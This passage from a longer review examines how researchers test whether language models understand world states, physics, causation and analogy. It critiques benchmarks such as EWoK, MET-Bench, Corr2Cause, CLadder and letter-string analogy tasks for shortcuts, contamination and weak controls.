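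Later models improved quickly. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of changing states, especially when they reasoned step by step, while older models often went wrong after a certain number of steps. *MET-Bench* reports that all eight reasoning models it covers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored perfectly over ten swaps on a simpler task, a shell game described in words.

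### Shortcuts that remained

Each object in the box task exists only once, so taking the jar out of Box 2 has the same result as deleting it from the whole scenario. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internals of three models and found signs that the models were deleting the object everywhere. They then wrote new items on which this gives the wrong answer, and tried them on two of the models. The table shows how often each of the two wrongly left the object out.

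| New item | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and someone removes one of the pills | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |
| An instruction says to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |

The hat item is the weakest evidence, because a person given that instruction might assume the speaker had named the wrong box. The pill item has no such ambiguity. Both models date from before 2025 and the larger one did better on every item, so newer models may not make these mistakes. But a perfect score on the original task wouldn't show that a model doesn't make them.

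In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) thought the box task was more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The reader has to say where the key is. They gave the stories to language models and to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one. When people had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on stories with three objects and three containers. Two models from 2024 with about 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were almost perfect at every level.

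Much smaller models also did well when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to a right and a wrong continuation of the story. Pythia reached human-level accuracy with only 410 million weights. Replacing the objects with nonsense words or absurd objects such as a volcano changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not relying on which things people usually keep in drawers.

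However, a model can solve these stories with a simple rule, by finding the last sentence that moves the object and naming the container it went into. The rule works as well for a volcano as for a key, so using nonsense words doesn't reveal whether a model follows it. The simulated "fraudsters" in the Animal-AI study used a similar strategy, always going to where they had last seen the reward. Some of the two-choice items are even easier. In one, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the model has to prefer a continuation in which she takes it out of the bag to one in which she takes it out of a drawer. The story hasn't mentioned a drawer, so a model that favours words it has already seen will get this right. It would be a better test to have Dora carry the bag to another room and then ask which room the photo is in.

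### Everyday concepts in pairs

A model can keep track of a box's contents while knowing little about what they are like. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use basic concepts such as left, friend or transparent. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". Each target fits only one context, so a model can't find the answer from the target alone.

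The researchers score each item using the probability that the model gives to each target after each context. The model earns half a point if the first target is more probable after the first context than after the second, and another half point if the second target is more probable after the second context than after the first. A model that ignores the contexts should get about 50% overall.

The dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains. The table gives an example from each domain, with the average human score and the highest model score in that domain.

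| Domain | What a solver has to know, for example | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude to someone is insulting | 100% | 94.5% |
| Social properties | A dependable person is trustworthy | 99.7% | 90.5% |
| Social relations | The person who pays the salary is the boss | 99.2% | 85.6% |
| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more doesn't have enough | 98.6% | 82.3% |
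| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 97.5% | 77.8% |
| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, B is right of A | 95.8% | 74.9% |
| Material properties | People can see through transparent things | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Material dynamics | Liquid pours and fabric folds | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves towards the ground | 91.0% | 75.9% |
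| Physical relations | The thing that takes up more space is bigger | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| Physical dynamics | A ball that rotates as it moves is rolling | 83.3% | 92.0% |

Overall, people scored 95.1%, and the best of the 20 models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1%. People made some real mistakes. For example, many accepted that a bakery north of someone would be south of them after they turned around.

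The models' scores also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the names and objects in the items changed some models' scores by as much as seven points. Models, unlike people, tended to do better where a crude program that only compares word associations did better. That program scored 39% overall, so word associations can't account for the models' success, but they probably influenced it.

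The scoring rule can also give a model the full point when it assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Suppose a model gives "The piano is right of Ali" a probability of 0.020 after Ali turns left and 0.015 after Ali turns right. It gives "The piano is left of Ali" probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012 in the same two cases. Each sentence is more probable after the turn it fits, so the model earns the full point. Yet after Ali turns right, the model still gives "right" a higher probability than "left", although the piano is now on Ali's left. The score therefore shows only that the turn shifted the model's probabilities in the correct direction.

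Asking the models directly gave lower scores in nearly all cases. When the models rated how much sense each combination made, with no credit for ties, Llama 3 70B scored 58.8%, compared with 77.5% on the probability measure. MPT-7B fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, mostly because it gave everything the same rating. These models are all from 2024 or earlier. In part of *MET-Bench*, a newer test that depends on some of the same spatial concepts, a model predicts what a player in the video game Minecraft will find after walking or turning. With the scenes described in words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right one of four in 88.4% of cases.

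### The same game in words and pictures

If a model represents a cup game as cups and a ball, it should not matter much whether each swap is described in a sentence or shown in a picture. *MET-Bench* compares the two formats. In its shell game, a model reads where the ball starts and then receives ten swaps, either as short texts such as "1 swap 3" or as still images of the same swaps. In its chess task, the model must give the position of every piece after ten moves.

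OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason in steps, got 94.8% of shell games right from text but only 32.4% from images, which is about the same as guessing. When shown one image at a time, it correctly identified which cups changed places every time. When it converted all the images to text before reasoning, its score rose to 91.8%. The model had difficulty reasoning from a series of images, even though it could already do the necessary reasoning in text.

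The strongest models have closed this gap for short games. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% from images, and GPT-5.2 scored 99%. In chess, Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 99% of the squares right in both forms. A model that repeated the starting position would get about 75% right, because ten moves leave most of the board unchanged.

The researchers designed the images to be easy to read, so these results don't rule out perception as the problem in other tests. In Liu and Lee's videos of moving cups, Gemini 3 Pro often listed swaps that had not happened.

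A training experiment gives better evidence about what a model has learned. Researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on shell games described in text. Its score on text rose from 37.6% to 92.2%, but its score on images did not improve. Training on images raised the image score to 90.4% but left the text score near chance. A person who learned the game from pictures would not have to learn it again from sentences. The model seems to have learned a separate procedure for each format, which testing on only one format would not have revealed.

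### Taxi routes without a map

A model's knowledge of a city's streets can be checked against a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, without showing them a map. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. They appeared to have learned the street plan of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

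Legal moves in a game are weak evidence that a model represents a world. In one variant of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead than the next move, with two measures:

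- **Compression** uses two routes that lead to the same place. The same onward directions are legal after both, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones. The score is the proportion of pairs for which it does.
- **Distinction** uses two routes that lead to different places, so that some onward directions are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the proportion of these that the model also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the proportion of the differences the model draws between the two places that are real.

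The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero, because it treats all boards alike. The taxi models were also far from having a correct map by these measures. The researchers reconstructed the street plan implied by each model's routes and found streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

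On an ability-based account of understanding, the detours matter more than the strange maps. Finding a way around a closed street means answering a what-if question about the city, which someone who knows how the streets connect can do. The models had learned a great deal about taxi rides, but not enough about Manhattan's streets to find these detours.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same idea to physics. Newton's laws predict orbits, as Kepler's do, but also other things, such as forces. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

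To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they examined how it generalised from a little new information. They call this method an inductive bias probe. A simple case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on a small set of walks with their labels. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the model represents positions, it should always give the same label to two walks that end in the same place, and it should often give different labels to walks that end in different places. The researchers score each of these tendencies from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer that made only legal moves scored 0.48 and 0.68. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and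 0.92. (On the board game Othello, too, models made almost entirely legal moves but scored well below 1.)

The researchers trained the orbit model further on examples of the correct force between a planet and its sun, had it predict the force in other cases, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one sample of solar systems, the search instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples produced a different formula, and all were wrong. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

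They also gave a small version of the task to three general-purpose models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and a number for ten of those moments, and the models had to predict the other numbers. It mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. In the printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law this product depends only on the masses, which don't change, so it should be the same at every moment. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the missing number is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise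 that it applied.

A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), disputes how far the orbit model's failure generalizes to other transformers. In its simplified version of the experiment, what the model learns depends on how much history it is given. With a long history, the model fits ellipses, as Kepler did, but with only the last two positions, it learns something like Newton's mechanics. Two positions are nearly enough to predict the next one, because they show how fast the planet is moving. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, the next position is approximately 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt², where xₜ is the current position, xₜ₋₁ the previous one and a the acceleration due to gravity. A model without enough history to fit an ellipse has to learn how a depends on distance.

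The model that fits ellipses also has a world model, but not Newton's. The method requires testers to name a world model before testing for it, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, so a poor score doesn't show what the system has learned instead.

### A robot arm that takes typed commands

Most of these tests end with a description or a prediction, but the object manipulation task, proposed in the early days of GPT-4, would have a language model use a robot arm with a claw to move real objects on a table. The model gets written instructions and a camera image, and answers with one of a few fixed commands, such as moving forward six inches or closing the claw. It then gets a new image, or an error message if the command was invalid, and continues until it says it has finished. In one version, it has to sort red and blue cubes and pyramids into four buckets.

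Developers could probably train a model to do well on any one version, so each laboratory would invent its own goals, objects and commands, and keep them secret until the test. People would also attempt the task by typing the same commands. This would remove the advantage they get from having hands, and would show whether the task is possible and the instructions are clear.

An informal trial in text shows why that second check matters. The instructions gave coordinates for a banana, a book and a claw, and ChatGPT repeatedly failed to put the banana on the book. But the banana extended to 9 centimetres along the table and the book began at 8, so the banana started partly inside the book. The sample answer also described a move to the left as a move down. A person would probably have noticed both mistakes. The mistakes don't explain every failure, since GPT-4 still made the objects collide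 after the tester corrected the overlap.

The stream of new images is a weakness in the design, because a model could move the claw a little, look, and move it again without predicting where anything would end up. Testers could prevent this by withholding the image for several commands at a time. They could also put lids on the buckets and later ask for a particular cube back, which would test object permanence as well.

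Because a model might also fail from poor vision, the proposal includes a two-player version. The first player, a person or a model, knows the goal but can't see the table. The second, always a person, sees the table but can only describe the scene or answer questions from a fixed list, such as what is under the claw. The second player isn't told the goal, so they can't give it away as Clever Hans's questioners gave away answers. The list of questions is hard to get right, because the first player needs enough information to succeed but shouldn't be able to get the spatial reasoning from the answers.

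The Minecraft task in *MET-Bench* comes fairly close to both versions. The model gets a scene and a series of low-level commands, such as walking forward eight blocks and then attacking, and picks the scene that results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when the scenes were described in words and 41.8% when they were shown as images. Guessing would score about 25%. A tester who used only images would have badly underestimated what the model could predict. Part of the gap may be due to missing information, since the written scenes state details, such as the player's position, that the model has to infer from an image. In both formats, the model is given the commands and never chooses one. To match the proposal, it would have to plan its own moves towards a goal, in a version of the game that its developers had not seen.

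## How is understanding of cause and effect tested?

The taxi models had learned which turns usually follow one another in Manhattan, but they performed badly when a street was closed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes this kind of gap more generally by sorting questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

A question about association concerns what tends to occur together, and its answer has the form P(Y | X), the probability of Y among the cases where X happened. A question about an intervention concerns what would follow if someone made X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). A counterfactual question concerns how a case that has already happened would have turned out if X had been different. Woodward's what-if questions are about interventions and counterfactuals.

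### Two treatments for kidney stones

A 1986 study of kidney-stone treatments by Clive Charig and colleagues has become a standard example in statistics. The table shows how often each treatment succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

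Treatment A had a higher recovery rate than treatment B for both small and large stones. At the level of association, B still looks better, because 83% of all the patients who had it recovered, a higher share than for A. A's overall rate is lower because doctors gave it mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

A patient choosing a treatment needs to know about an intervention: how many people would recover if everyone had A, or if everyone had B? Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the success rates for each size need those weights:

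- For A, 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% is about 83%.
- For B, 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% is about 78%.

This calculation, called adjustment, is correct only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the result. The table can't show whether that is true.

Now suppose that B has failed for a patient with a large stone. Would A have worked? The table isn't enough to answer this counterfactual question, even with the same assumption. B fails for 31% of such patients, and A works for 73%. A might work for everyone for whom B fails. Or it might work for the 69% whom B cures and only another 4% of patients, who make up about 14% of those for whom B fails. The probability that A would have worked could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 100%, and narrowing that range requires knowing more about how the treatments work.

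*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that generalises the point. Without some assumption about what causes what, observational data alone can't uniquely determine the answers to causal questions. Language models can get round this limit because people write down what they have learned about causes. Someone could discover that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements from many cities and mountains, or read it in Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia can give the right answer without analysing any measurements.

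The kidney stone example has this problem. Textbooks and websites give the numbers, the paradox and the solution, so a model may choose A because it has memorised the answer.

### New names and new numbers

A tester can make recall less useful by inventing the treatments and changing the figures. Suppose gardeners treat sick plants with zorp or tave. Zorp saves 72 of 80 plants in the sun and 60 of 120 in the shade, and tave saves 114 of 120 in the sun and 48 of 80 in the shade. Tave saves a larger share overall (81% to 66%) and after adjusting for sunlight (77.5% to 70%). A model that has only learned to pick the treatment with the worse total will wrongly choose zorp.

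The tester can also keep the famous numbers but change how they came about. Suppose doctors choose the treatment by tossing a coin and measure the stone a week after treatment instead of before it. The treatment now partly determines the stone's size. B leaves 270 of its 350 patients with small stones, while A leaves only 87. Adjusting for size would hide part of B's benefit, so the overall figures give the right comparison, and B is better. A model that repeats the textbook answer will choose A.

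### From correlation to cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 generated items with no everyday content, only variables named by letters. Each item lists which variables are correlated and includes a causal claim, and the model has to say whether the claim must be true.

Their program first draws all 6,325 distinct causal diagrams with two to six variables, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It then works out which variables in each diagram would be correlated and which independent, either outright or once the values of others are known. Different diagrams can produce the same pattern, so the program groups those that do. A claim such as "A directly causes B" counts as valid only if it is true of every diagram in the group.

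Suppose there are no hidden variables. If A and C are each correlated with B but independent of each other, only one diagram fits, in which A and C both cause B. The claim that A directly causes B is therefore valid. If A and C are instead correlated but become independent once B is known, three diagrams fit. A could cause B, which causes C; C could cause B, which causes A; or B could cause both. The claim that A directly causes B is then invalid, because it holds only in the first of these diagrams.

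About 15% of the test items are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid items it labels "valid". GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. GPT-3 Curie, an older model that answered "valid" every time, scored 26.4. The best of the 17 models, a version of BART trained on natural language inference, scored 33.4.

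After further training, a version of RoBERTa scored 94.7. But its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they replaced A, B and C with Z, Y and X. Since neither change affects the reasoning, much of what the model had learned was about the wording and the letters.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, got better results from five models without this training. They took each model through a standard procedure one question at a time. The procedure starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links between those that are independent, and then works out the direction of the remaining links. The improvement persisted after renaming and rewording. Because it came from a model using a procedure that people chose, it is weaker evidence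 about what the model can do alone.

### CLadder and its patterns

CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, has more recent scores and covers all three of Pearl's levels. It describes the causal diagram and requires the model to use it, whereas Corr2Cause requires the model to work out the diagram. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a CLadder item consists of a diagram, a query, a program that computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template that turns everything into a short story with probabilities.

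To keep models from relying on common sense, CLadder replaces the nouns in some items with nonsense words and uses causes and effects in others that contradict what people would expect. Early models did only slightly better than guessing. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 9,866 newly generated items, and the model got 94.7% right when it reasoned before answering. On CLadder's original items, it scored 94.1% on those with nonsense words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, so it was not relying on remembered facts about the world.

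Clarke and colleagues still doubt that the models reason about causes, because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment give two probabilities first, and a solver can answer by comparing only those two. In another type, about collider bias, the answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always no, whatever the numbers. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 86.8% using features such as word choice and the order of the numbers.

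The table gives scores for all the items and for two of the ten question types. Deterministic counterfactuals are questions about what would have happened in a system without randomness. The last column gives scores on CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | All CLadder items | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
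|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 55.6% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that recent models trained on CLadder items, which people have copied to many public websites, and learned their patterns. They mention a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. They also trained four smaller models on 2,000 items each, and all four then scored above 80%.

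Clarke and colleagues next removed information that a solver should need. Without the causal diagram and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the first probability, the second or all of them, the models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%.

They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but that is too low for the versions with only one number missing. If two numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, someone who sees one of them can guess which is larger correctly 75% of the time. A model might also infer a missing diagram from the probabilities that remain, or guess from what it knows about the story. The answers to single questions are harder to defend. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost always got it wrong after Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

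Some of their own scores are also evidence against their explanation. Collider bias has the simplest pattern, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 70% on it with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both models scored above 93% when they reasoned first. The patterns the random forest used can't explain the models' high scores, although the models may have found subtler ones.

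The models' CounterBench scores suggest that their success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar questions. But a random forest with no causal knowledge scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the benchmark evidently has its own patterns that predict the answers. Oddly, every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 scored about 50%, with or without reasoning. Someone should check the answer key and the scoring before anyone treats these scores as evidence that the models lack causal reasoning.

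### Questions with no single answer

Most real what-if questions come without a diagram or a list of probabilities. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended ones from sources such as online forums, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Good answers can reach different conclusions, so the researchers score the explanation instead.

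GPT-5.4 scores each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into a diagram of causes and effects and checks what share of the links the answer clearly supports. It also grades the answer against a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise and including the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1, but these scores are not percentages of questions answered correctly. The first measure checks whether the text states a causal link, not whether the link exists in the world, and an answer can lose points if GPT-5.4 draws a link that the answer's writer never intended. The main results include no human answers, so they don't show how well a knowledgeable person would do. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses worth investigating, including gaps in the chain of causes and answers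 that went back to describing the real world.

Barman and colleagues propose the Scientific Understanding Benchmark, which would use what-, why- and what-if questions to test understanding of science more systematically. Experts in each field would write the questions and could give some more weight than others. People could take the same tests as machines.

They distinguish three kinds of why-question, and the kidney stone example can illustrate each. The first is about a single fact, such as why A succeeds less often with large stones. The second is about a contrast, such as why B rather than A has the better overall success rate. The third is about a resemblance, such as why both treatments do worse with large stones. A tester can choose unusual contrasts so that an explanation copied from a textbook won't fit.

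What-if questions also vary in how far they depart from the familiar case. For a weight on a spring, a solver can work out how a stiffer spring would affect the period by changing a number in the usual formula. If the question is what happens when the spring breaks, the solver has to recognise that the formula no longer applies.

Barman and colleagues also propose testing whether a system can pass on its understanding. A student takes a test, talks to a human or machine teacher, and then takes a second test with different questions on the same material. The student's improvement measures the teaching, but the teacher's understanding has to be tested separately, since an expert may teach badly or have a slow student. Barman and colleagues also suggest recording a machine's answers to questions that nobody can answer yet, and grading them once scientists know the correct answers.

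### Mops, pencils and whistles

Causal knowledge also affects how people use ordinary words. In 2004 Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues tested a theory of how people think about artefacts, called HIPE after history, intention, physical structure and events. According to the theory, whether something works as a mop depends directly on its structure and on what the user does with it. The maker's purpose and the user's goal matter mostly because they influence the structure and the action, so they should make little difference once people know the structure and the action.

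Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, gave the original stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle to three language models. In the mop story, Jane ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up spills. John later finds it and presses the cloth against some spilled water. Other versions change one element, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. The models rated from 1 to 7 how likely John is to have wiped up the water, how well the story illustrates the function of a mop, and how suitable the name "mop" is for the object.

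The table shows how far each change lowered the average rating for the first question, across all three objects.

| What the story changes | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4's results also matched people's closely on the other questions, with an overall correlation of 0.92. When the question was about an object's name, the object's structure had the most effect on both GPT-4's and people's answers, which makes sense because misusing a mop doesn't turn it into something else.

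The correlation between GPT-3's answers and people's was 0.67 on the same scale and 0.81 with yes-or-no answers. When it gave ratings, GPT-3 followed the theory in only three of the six comparisons between direct and indirect causes, as many as chance would produce. Falcon-40B, a model with public weights, followed the theory in all six. But it failed a second experiment, in which changing both the history and the goal should lower the ratings more than changing either one alone. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both passed that experiment.

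Musker and Pavlick are cautious about GPT-4's success. Psychologists had taken people's answers as a sign that their concepts are grounded in physical objects and goals. If a model without that grounding gives the same answers, the test may not detect grounding in people either. The stories had also been in print for nearly 20 years, so GPT-4 may have trained on the article and its findings. Versions with unfamiliar objects would help rule this out.

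### Two causes and one effect

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models to make the same 11 judgements that 48 students had made in an earlier experiment. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) had compared only four models with those students. Every item in the 2026 study describes two independent causes that can each produce the same effect. The original stories are about the economy, the weather or society. Another version gives the variables random names such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that no model could have read about them. Some prompts also contain irrelevant sentences.

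The items include no information about how common or how strong the causes are, so no single number is correct. Dettki and colleagues looked for patterns in the judgements instead. One pattern is explaining away: if a lawn is wet, either rain or a sprinkler may be responsible, and learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely. Learning about the other cause lowers people's estimates by only about 10 percentage points, and most of the models lowered theirs by much more. When people know nothing about the effect, they also tend to let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other, although the causes are independent. Most of the models avoided this mistake.

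People left more room for causes that the story didn't mention, which may explain part of the difference. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler are each present half the time, and that each wets the lawn 80% of the time. If nothing else can wet the lawn and it hasn't rained, a wet lawn means a 100% chance that the sprinkler was on. If it has rained, the chance is 55%, so explaining away lowers it by 45 points. If something else wets the lawn 30% of the time, the chance is 74% without rain and 53% with it, a difference of only 21 points. Someone who suspects other causes should therefore do less explaining away, so people's low figure may not be entirely error. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't say whether to consider other causes.

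Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers whether the names were meaningful or random, and with or without the irrelevant text. Many other models did less explaining away when the irrelevant text was included, and step-by-step reasoning mostly restored it. The results with random names are good evidence that the stronger models can apply a causal structure they have just read about. However, the tests cover only one simple structure, and people did not take the versions with random names or irrelevant text.

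### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models "talk causality" without being causal. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. The correlations such a model learns are between questions and written statements of causal facts. In their terms, the model knows that altitude affects temperature but doesn't understand it.

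Zečević and colleagues admit that they can't prove this, because they would have to find the relevant facts in the training data. Their experiments mostly showed that the models of the time were unreliable. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" correctly. It got none right out of six that used the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly, but the researchers warn that it may have been trained on an earlier version of their paper.

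In one reply, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that language models were very accurate at identifying which of two things causes the other, on a standard collection of real examples. Zečević and colleagues point out that the models were given only the names of the variables and none of the measurements. A model that only repeats what it read in training could do well on such a test. Zečević and colleagues add that Kıcıman and colleagues themselves accept recitation as a reasonable explanation. High scores on familiar pairs of causes and effects therefore don't help settle the dispute.

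Barman and colleagues object to the parrot comparison for a different reason. They hold that understanding is an ability, so nobody should dismiss a model merely because it learned by predicting words. The theorem about observational data doesn't rule out such an ability either, because it concerns what can be inferred about a system without causal assumptions, and a CLadder item states those assumptions. A model that has learned to derive an answer from a diagram and some probabilities can do so for a system it has never encountered.

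The results with invented names are evidence against the conjecture as Zečević and colleagues state it. No training text describes how two randomly named variables affect a third, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements about them follow the causal structure in the prompt. GPT-5.5's score on CLadder's nonsense words is weaker evidence against the conjecture, because the model may have learned patterns from published items.

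These results don't rule out a broader version of the conjecture, in which a model might recite ways of answering instead of facts, as RoBERTa did when it depended on the letters in Corr2Cause. Clarke and colleagues suggest testing for this with a generator unseen outside the research team, or at least comparing each model with a simple classifier trained on the public items. But the broader the conjecture, the more it also applies to people. Zečević and colleagues note that children sometimes solve maths problems by following steps mechanically, and a student who learns adjustment from a textbook may begin in the same way. The version in which doctors toss a coin and measure the stones afterwards would show whether the student, or the model, can also recognise when not to adjust.

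## Which controls separate understanding from pattern matching?

A control changes a test so that one explanation of success now predicts failure while another still predicts success. The horse Clever Hans could no longer answer once Pfungst made sure nobody present knew the answer. With language models, testers can change the rules of a familiar puzzle, change details that should make no difference, ask for the rule as well as the answer, or invent a language that no model has read.

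### A scrambled alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies to study how people see one situation as similar to another. In one example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and people have to decide what i j k l should change to. Most answer i j k m, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3 on new problems in which a string of letters changes in one of six ways, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters into order. In the harder problems, the solver has to apply the change to a string of a different form, such as one that runs backwards. GPT-3 did better on average than 57 undergraduates and tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as they did. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to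 reason by analogy, although nobody had trained it on such problems.

But the ordinary alphabet appears many times in GPT-3's training data, and GPT-3 may have relied on that familiarity. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore put the letters in a random order. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), a reply to this criticism, works through a problem with a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t and, after one more letter, continues j r q a h v g m.

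In a reordered alphabet, m comes two places after v, and f is followed by z and then t. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? The last letter moves on two places, so the answer is k w b t. A solver who moved it only one place would answer k w b z. Knowing that g follows f in the ordinary alphabet doesn't help.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 263 people and three GPT models on alphabets made unfamiliar by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so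 failure to follow the instructions does not explain their lower scores. On harder problems the gap narrowed, mostly because people did badly too. When the new string also differed from the example in one other way, people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

In the published version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that the models had difficulty with counting places in a list, rather than with analogy. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems, but it solved about as many as people did when it could write and run code. It used the code only to look up each letter's position. The same version scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Without code, GPT-4 could correctly say how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time. In the preprint, the researchers also checked for contamination by testing a second alphabet they had just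 made up, and the score was nearly the same.

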